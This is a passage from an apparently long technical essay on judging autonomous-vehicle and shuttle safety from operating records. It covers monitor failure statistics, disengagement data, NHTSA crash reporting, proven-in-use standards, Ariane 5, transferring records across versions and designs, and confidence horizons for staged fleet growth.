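This is because how strongly a failure counts against a monitor depends on how much more likely a bad monitor is to produce it than a good one. If the type of failure isn't recorded, only the total failure rates matter. In this example, good and bad monitors have nearly equal rates, so one failure is only weak evidence that the monitor is bad. If the type is recorded, a sceptic can suppose that a good monitor nearly always fails in the other way and makes this particular mistake only once in 10^15 decisions. A bad monitor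 would then be about 100,000 times more likely to make it, and outweighing that evidence would take a great deal of operation without failures.

If an assessor can justify a minimum only for the total failure rate, and not for each type of failure, the sceptic can suppose that a good monitor never makes the type of mistake in the log. One such mistake then reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, and no amount of failure-free operation will restore it.

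Better data can leave the assessor less confident because the guarantee behind the conservative method holds only for the data and statistical model the assessor gives it. For any prior, the confidence calculated from the total number of failures is a weighted average of the confidence for each possible mixture of failures, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. An assessor who doesn't know the types of failure should therefore do the calculation for every mixture and use the lowest answer. With two failures, this means trying two false alarms, two missed dangers, and one of each.

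The exact numbers shouldn't be taken too seriously. With a minimum of one in 10^12 for each type of mistake, the 10 trillion would fall by more than half, although it would still be hundreds of times the figure for the cruder log. The drop to zero also depends on a belief that few engineers would hold, since pedestrian detectors keep producing both false alarms and missed pedestrians in published tests. All of these results also assume that the analysts labelled every decision correctly and that successive decisions are independent, which is doubtful for decisions a fraction of a second apart. But the problem extends beyond types of failure. Salako and Muhammad cite work by Popov in which an analysis that ignored a vehicle's different operating modes sometimes gave less cautious results than one that included them.

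### Counting disengagements

A disengagement is a handover from the automated system to a human driver. Companies have many more disengagements than crashes, and disengagements per mile have tended to fall as companies drive more. This decline does not by itself prove that the vehicles are becoming safer.

Zhao and colleagues argue against doing so. Some disengagements begin when the vehicle detects a problem, and others when the driver decides to step in. Drivers sometimes step in when there is no danger, because they are nervous or the ride is uncomfortable. At other times neither the driver nor the vehicle notices a danger, nothing happens, and the log stays empty.

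The attendant's attention also changes over time. Suppose the shuttle gets into 100 dangerous situations in 10,000 miles, and the attendant takes over in 90 of them. After a quiet year the attendant is less watchful, and in the next 10,000 miles takes over in only 60 out of 100. Disengagements have fallen by a third although the shuttle drives exactly as it did before, and the number of dangers that nobody dealt with has risen from 10 to 40. A company whose reputation depends on the disengagement count also has an incentive to discourage takeovers.

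Even a perfectly measured trend would be weak evidence about the newest software. A series of updates can improve a vehicle on average while one of them makes it much worse. A forecast based on earlier versions will not reflect the bad update until failures occur sooner than expected. Zhao and colleagues say that no one has yet devised a sound argument that every update improves safety, and that doing so may be infeasible.

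They still see a use for the data. In earlier work, Zhao and colleagues fitted forecasting models to 51 months of disengagements reported by Waymo, a robotaxi company, and found that the models could help plan road tests. A forecast could also supply an assessor's prior confidence if analysts first removed the spurious events from the log, added the missed ones, and showed that the model's "99% confident" predictions came true about 99% of the time. Researchers have rarely checked the last of these.

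### Shadow operation

In shadow operation, the new system runs on a real vehicle and proposes actions, but a person or an older system does the driving. Engineers can compare the proposals with what the driver did over many miles, without exposing anyone to the new system's mistakes.

For a safety monitor, this removes much of the counterfactual problem. When the monitor calls for braking and the vehicle doesn't brake, the engineers can see whether a collision follows. (The human driver will often brake in a real emergency, so they can't see it every time.)

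Shadow operation creates its own counterfactual problem for driving software, because every proposal starts from a position that the driver chose. Once the software proposes turning left and the driver goes straight on, the rest of the journey is one the software would not have made. Software that tends to drift slightly towards the kerb might hit it after several seconds of steering, but in shadow operation the driver keeps the vehicle in the middle of the lane, so each proposal looks almost right.

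Engineers also can't see how other people would have responded to the software's actions, such as whether the car behind would have stopped in time if the software had braked abruptly, or whether a pedestrian would have stepped out because the vehicle hesitated. Comparing a proposal with what the driver did doesn't settle whether the proposal was correct, since the driver may have been wrong. Shadow operation is a good, inexpensive way to find bad proposals, but a long shadow record is not equivalent to the same number of miles with the software driving.

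### Crash reports in the United States

Companies or governments also have to decide how much of the record other people can see. In the United States, companies must report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. The current rules are in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect that June and covers automated driving systems, as well as assistance systems that both steer and control speed.

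A company must report a serious crash within five days of learning of it if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. A crash is serious if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, a crash is also serious if a vehicle needed towing. Companies report less serious crashes of automated vehicles monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, the automated vehicle was the only one involved, or the automated vehicle was the one that struck something.

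In some ways these rules are strict. Because of the 30-second window, a company can't leave out a crash on the grounds that the software handed over control just before the impact. It can't wait to report until it has confirmed the facts, since a news story or a lawsuit counts as notice. It must also report a crash between other road users if someone alleges that its vehicle contributed, for example by braking. Late, incomplete or untruthful reports can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

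But the rules don't require companies to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles drive. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's web page for the data, warns that the counts are not adjusted for exposure. Companies can also ask the agency to withhold three items from the public: the software version, whether the vehicle was within its approved operating conditions, and the written account of the crash. The agency still receives these items and can refuse the request. If it agrees, outside researchers lose the information they would need to compare software versions or to tell whether a crash happened within the approved conditions.

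Crashes can also be missing from the data. Automated vehicles usually have good sensors and send data to their operator, but assistance systems are mostly in private cars, and the manufacturer may never learn of a crash unless the owner reports it. NHTSA points out that a manufacturer with better data collection may therefore report more crashes than one with worse. Ranking manufacturers by the number of crashes they report could penalise those that keep better records.

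The 2025 version requires less than its predecessor. Companies no longer have to report the most serious crashes within one day, or file a monthly report when they have nothing to include. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, while the agency's own follow-up often took several days. NHTSA estimates that the total burden on companies has fallen from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208. FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) reports that the agency's chief counsel said the changes would let companies develop faster and spend less time on unnecessary process. The longer deadline seems a small loss. Dropping the empty monthly reports is a slightly bigger one, because outsiders can no longer distinguish a company that had no crashes from one that forgot to file.

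NHTSA uses the order mainly to find defects, and for that it doesn't always need to know how many miles the vehicles drove. In May 2026 it opened an investigation into Avride, a robotaxi company, after identifying 16 crashes in Texas, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. Some of the vehicles had changed lanes into the path of other cars. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* reports Avride's reply that its incidents per mile had steadily declined. In August Avride recalled 223 vehicles to replace software that could change lanes without yielding. Incidents per mile can fall while a serious fault remains, and 16 similar crashes were enough reason to look for one. But nobody could check Avride's claim using the federal crash data, which don't include mileage.

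Vehicles can also endanger people without crashing. A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance may contribute to a death elsewhere, and no crash report will include it. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA said there was a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles and that companies had to address it quickly, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). The agency can investigate such events when it hears of them, but the order doesn't require companies to report them.

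### The case for confidentiality

Aviation provides the best argument for keeping some reports confidential. In 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

Two years later NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers and others send reports of dangerous situations to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the reports. The regulator generally can't use the reports to punish the people who wrote them, and it waives penalties for many unintentional violations if the person reported within ten days. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes,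 and operators must report accidents separately.

Confidential reporting is a good source of explanations because people are more candid when a report can't end their career. It also reveals many near misses that nobody would otherwise know about. But people choose whether to report, so the number of reports doesn't show how often a problem occurs, and NASA itself warns against using it that way.

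This argument applies only partly to autonomous vehicles. A vehicle's sensors record a near miss whether or not anyone admits to it, so the raw log depends less on candour. Candour still matters for the engineers and attendants who know why something happened. Companies also have other reasons for secrecy. A detailed account of a crash can reveal how the software works, video shows passers-by who never agreed to be filmed, and the public may misread raw counts, as NHTSA warns.

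These are good reasons to protect accounts and video, but much weaker reasons to withhold mileage. According to the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin's *Congressman Wants to Know How Often Driverless Cars Block Police, Public Transit* (2025), Waymo has supported federal collection of total miles, saying it would allow industry-wide analysis. The case for disclosure is strong because an operator that wants to use public roads asks other people to accept a risk. If it alone holds the numbers, they can't check its claims about that risk, and other companies can't learn from its mistakes.

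### Who could hold the data

Two bills introduced in Congress in early 2026 would add mileage to the federal record, but at very different levels of detail. The U.S. Senate's *AV Safety Data Act* (2026) would require companies to report monthly mileage, broken down by model, major software version, county, type of road and whether anyone was in the vehicle. They would also have to report "unplanned stoppages", such as when a vehicle gets stuck in a traffic lane or obstructs a fire crew, and how many seconds each lasted. NHTSA would publish all of this as datasets and couldn't reduce the requirements for ten years.

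The other bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, would replace the current crash-reporting order with a national repository, which the law firm Sidley describes in *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. Manufacturers would report serious crashes and, for at least five years, their total automated miles each quarter. State and local transport agencies could use the repository but couldn't themselves demand the same crash reports. Quarterly totals would let people compare companies using federal data for the first time, but they could still hide a bad update in the way described above.

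The House bill would also require manufacturers to have a safety case for every automated driving system and to give it to the government on request. In testimony on an earlier draft, Brooks (2026), director of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected that manufacturers could hide crash details and that regulators would learn nothing about disengagements or other events short of a crash. According to Smart Cities Dive, he also objected that manufacturers wouldn't have to submit their safety cases routinely. Disengagement counts establish little, so their absence from the bill matters less than the absence of stoppages and near misses.

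An outsider would need the sensor data to judge whether a particular decision was right, because mileage and crash reports don't contain enough detail. It would be hard to publish all of that data without exposing private information and trade secrets, but an independent body could hold it. Airlines already pool flight data and safety reports in a programme run with MITRE, a nonprofit, so that analysts can study the whole industry without giving one airline's records to its competitors. A similar body for autonomous vehicles could count every company's false alarms and missed dangers by the same rule, and publish the counts alongside the miles driven. It would need legal power to obtain complete logs, since a company that could choose which logs to hand over would have a strong incentive to leave out the worst.

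## When a record applies to a new version, place or system

Even a complete log covers only what one version of the software did under past conditions. The authority is deciding about a different case, such as next month's software, a second town, a larger fleet or another company's shuttle. Applying the log to the new case therefore requires an argument that it shares whatever made the old one safe, and logging more miles in the old case can't establish that.

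### Software, place, people and scale

In *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, Schäbe and Braband (2015) treat a program as a fixed rule that turns a sequence of inputs into an output. A few of the possible sequences produce a wrong output, and the program fails when one of them happens to occur in use. Its failures therefore look random even though the faults were there from the start. Editing the program changes which sequences produce wrong outputs, so Schäbe and Braband conclude that a component with a bug fix usually has to count as a different component. Engineers may be able to show that a one-line fix to a small, modular program changed nothing else, but they can't easily show this for a retrained neural network, because training can alter every weight.

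A record from one place may not apply in another, even if the software is unchanged. Robotaxi crash rates, for example, differ between cities. Developers also don't always know what their software depends on. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) describes a program whose developers had deliberately avoided using GPS and had assured the assessors of this. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working as intended, a problem that no amount of operation with good reception would have revealed.

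People's behaviour can also change while the machine stays the same. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. One of the faults behind them appeared only if the operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds, and operators needed practice before they could type that fast. On Schäbe and Braband's rough assumptions, the machines had given about 50,000 treatments before the first incident, but in some of those the operator was still too slow to trigger the fault. Bystanders adapt too, so the shuttle's first year of data won't include pedestrians who step out in front of it because they have learned that it always stops.

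A record may also be too short for the amount of operation it has to cover. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) considers an airliner with about 1,000 test flights before certification. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer with no other evidence would give it even odds of another 1,000 flights without failure, but only about one chance in 62,000 of completing the 62 million flights that the Airbus A320 series had made by then. The paper argues that the first approval need only cover a small fleet for, say, six months, and that the evidence can grow with the fleet. But a larger fleet also faces new conditions. For example, fifty shuttles may have to pass each other in narrow streets, which a single shuttle never does, and a faulty update can strand all of them at once.

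### Proven in use

Engineers often have to decide whether an old component can go into a new product. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, and ISO 26262, the equivalent for road vehicles, both accept an argument called "proven in use". A company that didn't develop a component under the standard's rules can try to show from field data that it is safe enough. According to *Assurance of System Safety* (2019), IEC 61508 requires the company to show that dangerous design faults are unlikely enough for every safety function that uses the component to reach its required level of safety.

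*Can An E/E/PE Safety-Related System Contain Hardware And/Or Software*, a help page from the industrial controls maker Omron, reproduces the standards body's explanation that the earlier conditions of use must be the same as the new ones or "sufficiently close". If they differ in any way, a company must show, by analysis and testing, that hidden design faults are still unlikely enough. It must also consider how complex and novel the component is. Even with field data, it must still calculate how often the hardware will fail at random.

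Standards differ widely in how much operating history they require. *Beitrag zur Entwicklung einer alternativen Vorgehensweise* (Schlummer, 2012), a German thesis on proven-in-use arguments for cars, lists what IEC 61508 requires for "field experience": an unchanged specification, ten systems in different applications, 100,000 operating hours and at least a year of records. That is too little history for even the weakest of the standard's four levels for continuously running functions, which requires a failure rate below one in 100,000 hours. By the zero-failure bound, 100,000 hours without a failure support only a rate below about one in 33,000 hours.

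ISO 26262 is far stricter. In the 2010 draft that Schlummer examined, a component whose failure would be most dangerous must cause fewer than one potentially dangerous incident per billion hours. The draft requires only 70% confidence, so the record must cover about 1.2 billion hours without an incident, rather than the 3 billion needed for 95% confidence. At 400 hours of driving per car per year, a common assumption in the industry, that is a year of driving by three million cars. A supplier of brake controllers might have that much data, but a young robotaxi company would not. A company relying on such a record must also analyse any changes to the component and its surroundings, including a new position in the vehicle or an update to something it communicates with.

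Machine learning fits these rules badly. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) points out that the software binary and the processor must be identical to those in the record, and that the record may have to cover a year or more. A company that retrains its model every month would never build up a year of history for any version, and developers of AI agents also replace their models quickly.

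Writers disagree about how similar the old and new conditions have to be. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the software's future inputs must have an identical distribution to its past inputs, "not merely similar". Their example is a program with a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. The supplier's records leave this mode out because it isn't part of normal use. If a new customer's equipment occasionally produces that combination, the program will fail repeatedly, even though its inputs match the old ones in every other respect. Schäbe and Braband think it is enough for the statistical assumptions to hold approximately and for the old environment to be typical of the component's use.

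Taken literally, the strict rule would make almost every record useless, since no two winters are identical. But the example shows that counting matching inputs is the wrong way to measure similarity. If 1% of the inputs are new, the change is harmless when the component handles them as well as the old ones, but disastrous when it fails on all of them.

An example in an Indian edition of the standard, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2009), shows how much can depend on judging which past runs are relevant. A program has run 7.5 million times, and the assessor estimates that one run in 100 meets the conditions for counting as a test, giving 75,000 tests. If the program has 4,000 properties to test and each test covers one at random, the chance that at least one was never tested is about 1 in 35,000.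 The standard describes these estimates as conservative. But if only one run in 200 had met the conditions, the same calculation would give a 29% chance that at least one property remained untested.

### Ariane 5

Ariane 5, a European rocket, broke up about 39 seconds into the flight sequence of its first launch, on 4 June 1996. Its system for measuring movement and orientation had practically the same design as Ariane 4's, and almost the same software.

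One routine in that software aligned the sensors before launch. It served no purpose after lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds of flight, because on Ariane 4 this made it possible to restart an interrupted countdown quickly. Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently and didn't need the feature. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) presumes that the engineers kept it because they thought it unwise to change software that had worked well on Ariane 4.

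Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4. The routine calculated a value that depended on this speed, and the value was too large to convert to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The failed conversion caused the computer to shut down, as its specification required after any error of this type. The backup computer ran the same software and had already failed for the same reason. The main flight computer then processed diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket broke apart.

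This component would have passed a check for software changes alone. Engineers had found seven variables whose conversion could cause such an error. They protected four and left three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that these three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. But the project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the system's specification, and nobody tested the system against that trajectory. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found that a ground test with simulated accelerations would have exposed the fault.

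Schäbe and Braband suppose that the component worked on all 116 Ariane 4 missions, for about an hour each. This assumption is generous, because it includes launches up to 2003. Even so, the record is much too short for any level in IEC 61508. A longer record wouldn't have helped, because even ten thousand successful Ariane 4 flights would have contained no example of Ariane 5's horizontal speed. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board saw a "definite risk" in assuming that previous use on Ariane 4 had validated such critical equipment.

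### Beliefs about before and after

In practice, people tend to either accept an old record in full or discard it. Zhao and colleagues extended conservative Bayesian inference to let an old record count in part. As before, the assessor has confidence θ that the old version meets the engineering goal ε, and wants to show that the new version's failure rate is no higher than a weaker limit *p*. The assessor also states φ, the probability that the new version is no worse than the old one. The same method works for one version used in two cities.

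The least favourable prior puts all of the probability on three cases:

- Both versions just meet the goal ε. This has probability φ + θ − 1.
- Both versions just miss the limit *p*. This has probability 1 − θ.
- The old version is as safe as any vehicle could be, with a failure rate at the floor *f*, but the new one just misses the limit. This has probability 1 − φ.

After *m* miles with the old version and *n* with the new one, all without a mishap, the probability that the new version is within the limit is at least

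(φ + θ − 1)(1 − ε)^(m+n) / [(φ + θ − 1)(1 − ε)^(m+n) + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^(m+n) + (1 − φ)(1 − f)^m (1 − p)^n]

If φ + θ is 1 or less, the guaranteed confidence is zero.

In the earlier example, an assessor who was already 90% confident that the cars met the goal needed 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that they were no worse than human drivers. Suppose the old version has driven those miles. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse than the old one, the new version needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% certain, it needs about 19 million, and if 80% certain, about 170 million.

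The last figure is more than the old version needed when it had no record, because the assessor began with 90% confidence that the old version met the goal and has no such direct belief about the new one. The 90% and the 80% together imply only that the new version meets the goal with a probability of at least 70%. Starting from 70% and ignoring the old miles, the assessor would need about 194 million new miles, so the old record reduces the requirement by only around a tenth.

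Old miles reduce the number of new miles needed by so little because they are no evidence against the third case, in which the old version really was excellent and the new one is bad. Only new miles can be evidence against it. At 80% certainty, this case alone requires about 157 million new miles, however long the old record is.

A very long record for the old version can increase the amount of testing the new version needs. With 99% certainty, the new version needs no testing once the old one has driven about 92 million clean miles. But after about 14 billion it would need testing again, because a record that clean suggests that the old version was at the floor, and in the worst-case prior that is when the new version is bad. Zhao and colleagues call this "too good to be true". An assessor could probably avoid the problem by justifying a limit on how much worse the new version might be.

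*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the same approach to a vehicle that stays in one city with the same software while the season changes from winter to summer. The unit of exposure is a scenario, a short sequence of events on the road. For each season separately, the assessor is 80% confident that the vehicle fails in no more than one scenario in 10,000. The assessor is also 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. The claim is that the vehicle fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000.

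In this example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, or roughly one for every eight. An assessor with no winter record would need about 1,700 failure-free summer scenarios for 95% confidence under the single-setting formula, so the reduction of 120 is useful but modest. More winter driving would add less and less, since the 10% doubt about summer would remain.

### When "no worse than before" is wrong

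The 90% in this example is based on exposure to difficult conditions. Adverse scenarios, such as heavy traffic in the dark, make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving. Expecting fewer failures in summer is reasonable only if the list of adverse scenarios includes whatever makes this vehicle fail.

Suppose the shuttle fails in 1 in 1,000 adverse scenarios and 1 in 100,000 ordinary ones, giving a winter failure rate of about 1.5 in 10,000. If nothing else changed, the lower share of adverse scenarios in summer would reduce this to about 1 in 10,000. But suppose 2% of summer scenarios involve groups of children on bicycles, which nobody listed as adverse because there were none in winter, and the shuttle fails in 1 in 100 of these. Its summer failure rate is then about 3 in 10,000, twice the winter rate, even though the weather and light have improved.

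If a record gives the failure rate in each condition, an assessor can recalculate the overall rate for a new mix of conditions. This works only for conditions that appear in the record and in which the system still behaves as it did. It would not have worked for Ariane 5, because no Ariane 4 flight had followed a similar trajectory.

The assumption is harder to justify for software updates because they can introduce new faults. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave updates to future work. A company might point to its previous updates, but by Littlewood and Strigini's rule it would need 98 updates, all no worse than the versions they replaced, to be 99% confident that the next one is no worse. It would also have to know that this was true of each update, which takes a lot of driving per update if the mishap is at all rare.

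### Which class a system belongs to

Sometimes a new system has no earlier version, so the only records come from other products. Suppose a maker offers the town a new driverless shuttle called Birch, which uses a neural network and has cameras as its only sensors. Suppose also that driverless shuttles injure someone once in 200,000 trips, camera-only vehicles once in 50,000 and the maker's earlier vehicles once in 20,000. Birch has something in common with each group, so the town has to decide which rate to expect.

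Philosophers of probability call this the reference-class problem. Every system belongs to many classes with different records, and the records don't determine which class to use. Choosing the narrowest class, whose members are the most similar, doesn't help here. That class is camera-only shuttles from this maker, and it contains only Birch, which has made no trips.

The cause of a mishap is usually the best guide to which class of systems has a relevant record. Passengers who fall when a shuttle brakes may fall for similar reasons in any shuttle with standing room, so the relevant class is other shuttles. If the mishap is that the cameras miss a pedestrian, the relevant class is vehicles with similar cameras and software, including ones that aren't shuttles. The town may therefore need a different class for each type of mishap, and some types may have no class with a useful record.

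Older industries have rules for using records from some devices as evidence about others. Schlummer describes a German nuclear rule that lets a company use records from other units if they have comparable electrical parts, construction and design principles, and the same specified environment and operating conditions. The records must cover at least ten units over two years and 10 million hours in total. The process industry has pooled failures from about 40,000 protective devices at some 40 companies, and publishes typical failure rates for each group of devices. A company that uses one of the listed devices doesn't have to produce its own proof. These precedents are encouraging for components such as sensors and brakes, but much less so for driving software, because two programs with the same function may have almost nothing else in common.

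### Two shuttles with one function

Suppose a second maker's shuttle, Alder, has made a million trips on similar routes without injuring anyone. Alder uses laser sensors and hand-written braking rules. The town wants to know how much of Alder's record applies to Birch.

Each shuttle's injury rate has one part that comes from the job, such as other drivers running red lights, and another that comes from the shuttle's design. The zero-failure bound puts Alder's total below about one in 330,000 trips, so the part from the job must be below that too. This is useful information about the route, although the two shuttles might respond differently to the same red-light runner. Alder's record sets no limit on the part that comes from Birch's design.

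The town may still think that success with one shuttle is some evidence about the other. To see how much, suppose each shuttle is either good, with one injury per million trips, or bad, with one per 100,000, and that the town starts out 60% confident in each. Let *c* be the probability that the two share whatever makes a shuttle good or bad, so that they are either both good or both bad. Otherwise their qualities are independent. After a million clean trips, Alder is almost certainly good, and the town's confidence in Birch becomes

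c + 0.6(1 − c)

If the shuttles share only a function, *c* might be 0.1, and confidence in Birch would rise from 60% to 64%. Birch would then need about 263,000 clean trips of its own to reach 95%, compared with 282,000 without Alder's record. If Birch were a copy of Alder with different seats, *c* might be 0.9, and confidence would rise to 96% before Birch made any trips. In either case, another million clean trips by Alder would make almost no difference. The town would learn more by having an engineer find out what the two designs share.

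Bad news about Alder transfers to Birch in the same way. If Alder turned out to be bad, confidence in Birch would fall to 0.6(1 − *c*), which is 54% when *c* is 0.1 and 6% when *c* is 0.9.

The number of separate designs matters more than the number of trips when the claim is about all driverless shuttles. Two good designs with 100 million trips each count as only two successes, which under Littlewood and Strigini's rule justify 75% confidence that a third design will be good. Even that figure assumes that the third design resembles the first two and that the record includes any failures. Makers whose trials go badly tend to withdraw, so a record of only the shuttles still in service will make the next new design look safer than it is.

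## Expanding operation in stages

A new design with no closely related predecessors can build its own record only by operating. The usual compromise is staged deployment, in which an authority allows a little operation, observes the results, and then allows more. The town might start with one shuttle and add another every month as long as nobody gets hurt. How quickly it can add them depends on how much future operation a clean record can support.

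### The confidence horizon

In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate how much longer a system can run before the chance of any mishap exceeds a level that the authority has agreed to accept. They call this amount of future operation the confidence horizon, and they calculate it instead of trying to show that the failure rate is below some tiny limit. A town that will accept a 5% chance of a mishap during the next stage needs the horizon for 95% confidence.

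The calculation starts from the assessor's prior confidence, *P*, that the system has no dangerous fault at all. A system without one never causes a mishap, however long it runs. (Burst tyres and reckless drivers don't count here, only mishaps due to the driving software.) With probability 1 − *P* there is a fault, which causes a mishap with some unknown probability *q* on each trip. After *n* trips without a mishap, the probability that the next *m* trips will also be free of mishaps is

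[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(n+m)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^n]

Since nobody knows *q*, the assessor uses whichever value gives the lowest answer, as in other forms of conservative Bayesian inference. The worst case is an intermediate value, because a fault that often caused mishaps would probably have caused one already, and a fault that hardly ever causes them probably won't cause one in the next stage.

Suppose the town is 92% confident that its shuttle has no dangerous fault, has seen 10,000 clean trips, and wants to allow 50,000 more. The worst case is a fault that causes a mishap about once in 27,000 trips. A shuttle with that fault would have a 69% chance of completing its first 10,000 trips without a mishap, so the clean record lowers the probability of a fault only from 8% to 5.7%. If the fault exists, the chance that it causes a mishap in the next 50,000 trips is 84%. Multiplying the two gives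 a 4.8% chance of a mishap in those trips, just within the town's limit.

The same ratio holds for a record of any length. If *k* is the number of times its past operation that a system can safely repeat, then *k* is about 5 for an assessor with 92% prior confidence who wants 95%. Ten million clean trips would support 50 million more. Bishop and colleagues calculate the prior confidence that other values of *k* require:

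| Further operation, as a multiple of past operation (*k*) | Prior needed for 90% confidence | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 3 | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |

Most of the town's confidence comes from its prior. Before the first trip, it was already 92% confident that the shuttle would never cause a mishap. After 10,000 trips without one, it can be 95% confident that there will be none in the next 50,000. The zero-failure bound, which uses only the trips, allows a failure rate as high as one in 3,300, or about 15 mishaps in those 50,000 trips. An assessor who starts at 50% can have the same 95% confidence for only the next 2,000 trips.

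The prior also limits the total risk. If the 92% prior is right, the chance of a mishap over the shuttle's whole life is at most 8%. Approving each new stage doesn't add another 5%, because a shuttle with no dangerous fault will get through all of them.

The 92% figure could be wrong. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* suggests two ways to estimate such a figure for aircraft software. Researchers could ask certifiers how many of 100 programs that met a given standard would ever fail because of a particular kind of flaw, or, as Zhao and colleagues also suggest, count the programs in service that have never failed in this way. The paper accepts that certifiers may be overconfident and that a program that hasn't failed yet may still have a fault. A later paper, *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024), gives the Boeing 737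 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of how badly wrong an assessment made before operation can be.

### When the fleet grows

The horizon is measured in amount of operation, but authorities make decisions by the calendar. If the number of shuttles stays constant, operation is proportional to time, so two clean months support ten more. A growing fleet reaches the same horizon in less than ten months.

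Suppose a factory adds shuttles at a constant rate and each one makes the same number of trips per month. The number in service grows in proportion to time *t*, and the total number of trips grows in proportion to *t*². If *h* is the horizon in calendar time, the total by the end of the horizon has to be *k* + 1 times the total so far:

(t + h)² = (k + 1)t², so h = (√(k + 1) − 1)t

When *k* is 5, *h* is about 1.45*t*, so a year without a mishap supports roughly another year and five months, rather than another five years. The production rate doesn't appear in the formula because a factory that makes ten times as many shuttles also collects evidence ten times as fast.

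An increase in the rate is different, because the extra shuttles use up the horizon before they have added much to the record. After five years of steady production the horizon is 7.2 years. If the maker then opens a second, identical production line, the horizon satisfies

(5 + h)² + h² = 6 × 5²

and falls to 5.8 years. Quadrupling production would reduce it to 4.5 years, and it would take until about year eight to recover. If everyone knows in advance that the increase is coming, the horizon begins to shrink earlier, as soon as it extends past the date of the increase.

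Phasing the increase in fleet size reduces the drop in the horizon, the time the fleet would take to use up the operation its record supports. Bishop and colleagues give the example of a maker that runs five vehicles for two years and then adds ten a month. The pilot provides 120 vehicle-months of operation, which supports 600 more. Five vehicles would take ten years to use that up, but the growing fleet would take only about ten months. If the maker instead adds three vehicles a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months. The maker would have 84 fewer vehicles on the road at the end of that year, but the authority would have five more months to notice a problem and decide what to do about it.

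### Closed sites and public roads

Bishop and colleagues think the method suits some vehicles much better than others. Their "type Z" vehicles are few in number and do well-understood work in controlled places, such as a self-moving crane in a factory or a heavy truck in an open mine. "Type A" vehicles are cars that ordinary people buy by the million and take anywhere on public roads.

A mine truck's safety monitor could be simple enough for engineers to be fairly confident that it has no dangerous fault. The owner also has little reason to keep changing the software, and next year's work will be much like this year's. If a fixed group of trucks with a planned life of 30 years operates for its first five years without a mishap, and *k* is 5, the horizon covers the remaining 25 years.

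Nobody could reasonably be 92% confident that a mass-market car has no dangerous fault, but an assessor might be fairly confident that its accident rate is below some small limit. Early in testing, this is nearly as good. Suppose the assessor is 80% confident that a car has no more than one accident in 100 million kilometres and wants 90% confidence in each stage of testing, which makes *k* about 3. After one test car completes a clean month, the company can run three cars for the next month and then nine. By the end of the third month it has 13 vehicle-months of experience, enough to justify running the nine cars for another 4.3 months.

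At 10,000 kilometres per car per month, the first 100 vehicle-months total a million kilometres. A car at the limit would have about a 1% chance of an accident over that distance, so treating it as faultless makes little difference. Over 70 million kilometres the chance is about 50%. An acceptable car will therefore have an accident eventually, and in this model a single accident reduces the horizon to zero, because a system with no dangerous fault could not have had one. The model is useful for the first months of a type A deployment but not for the years in which most of the driving takes place. Frequent software updates shorten that useful period further.

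The town's shuttle falls between the two types. Its fixed route helps, but the route is a public street with children and cyclists. I would place it nearer to type A.

### Building a record at the public's risk

Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that building up test miles on public roads exposes the public to undue risk. If the vehicle turns out to be dangerous, the evidence is the injuries it has caused, mostly to people who never agreed to take part in the test.

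Koopman and Wagner (2020) propose an alternative in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*. They expect that companies will have to decide whether to deploy before they have enough accident data to be highly confident in the cars' safety. A responsible decision would then rest on a practical amount of testing, rigorous engineering, a good safety culture, and a commitment to learn from what happens on the road. A company could start with less statistical confidence than a traditional approach would demand, but it would have to monitor the vehicles more strictly and act on what it finds. It would track leading indicators, such as how often a car passes too close to a pedestrian, rather than wait for collisions.

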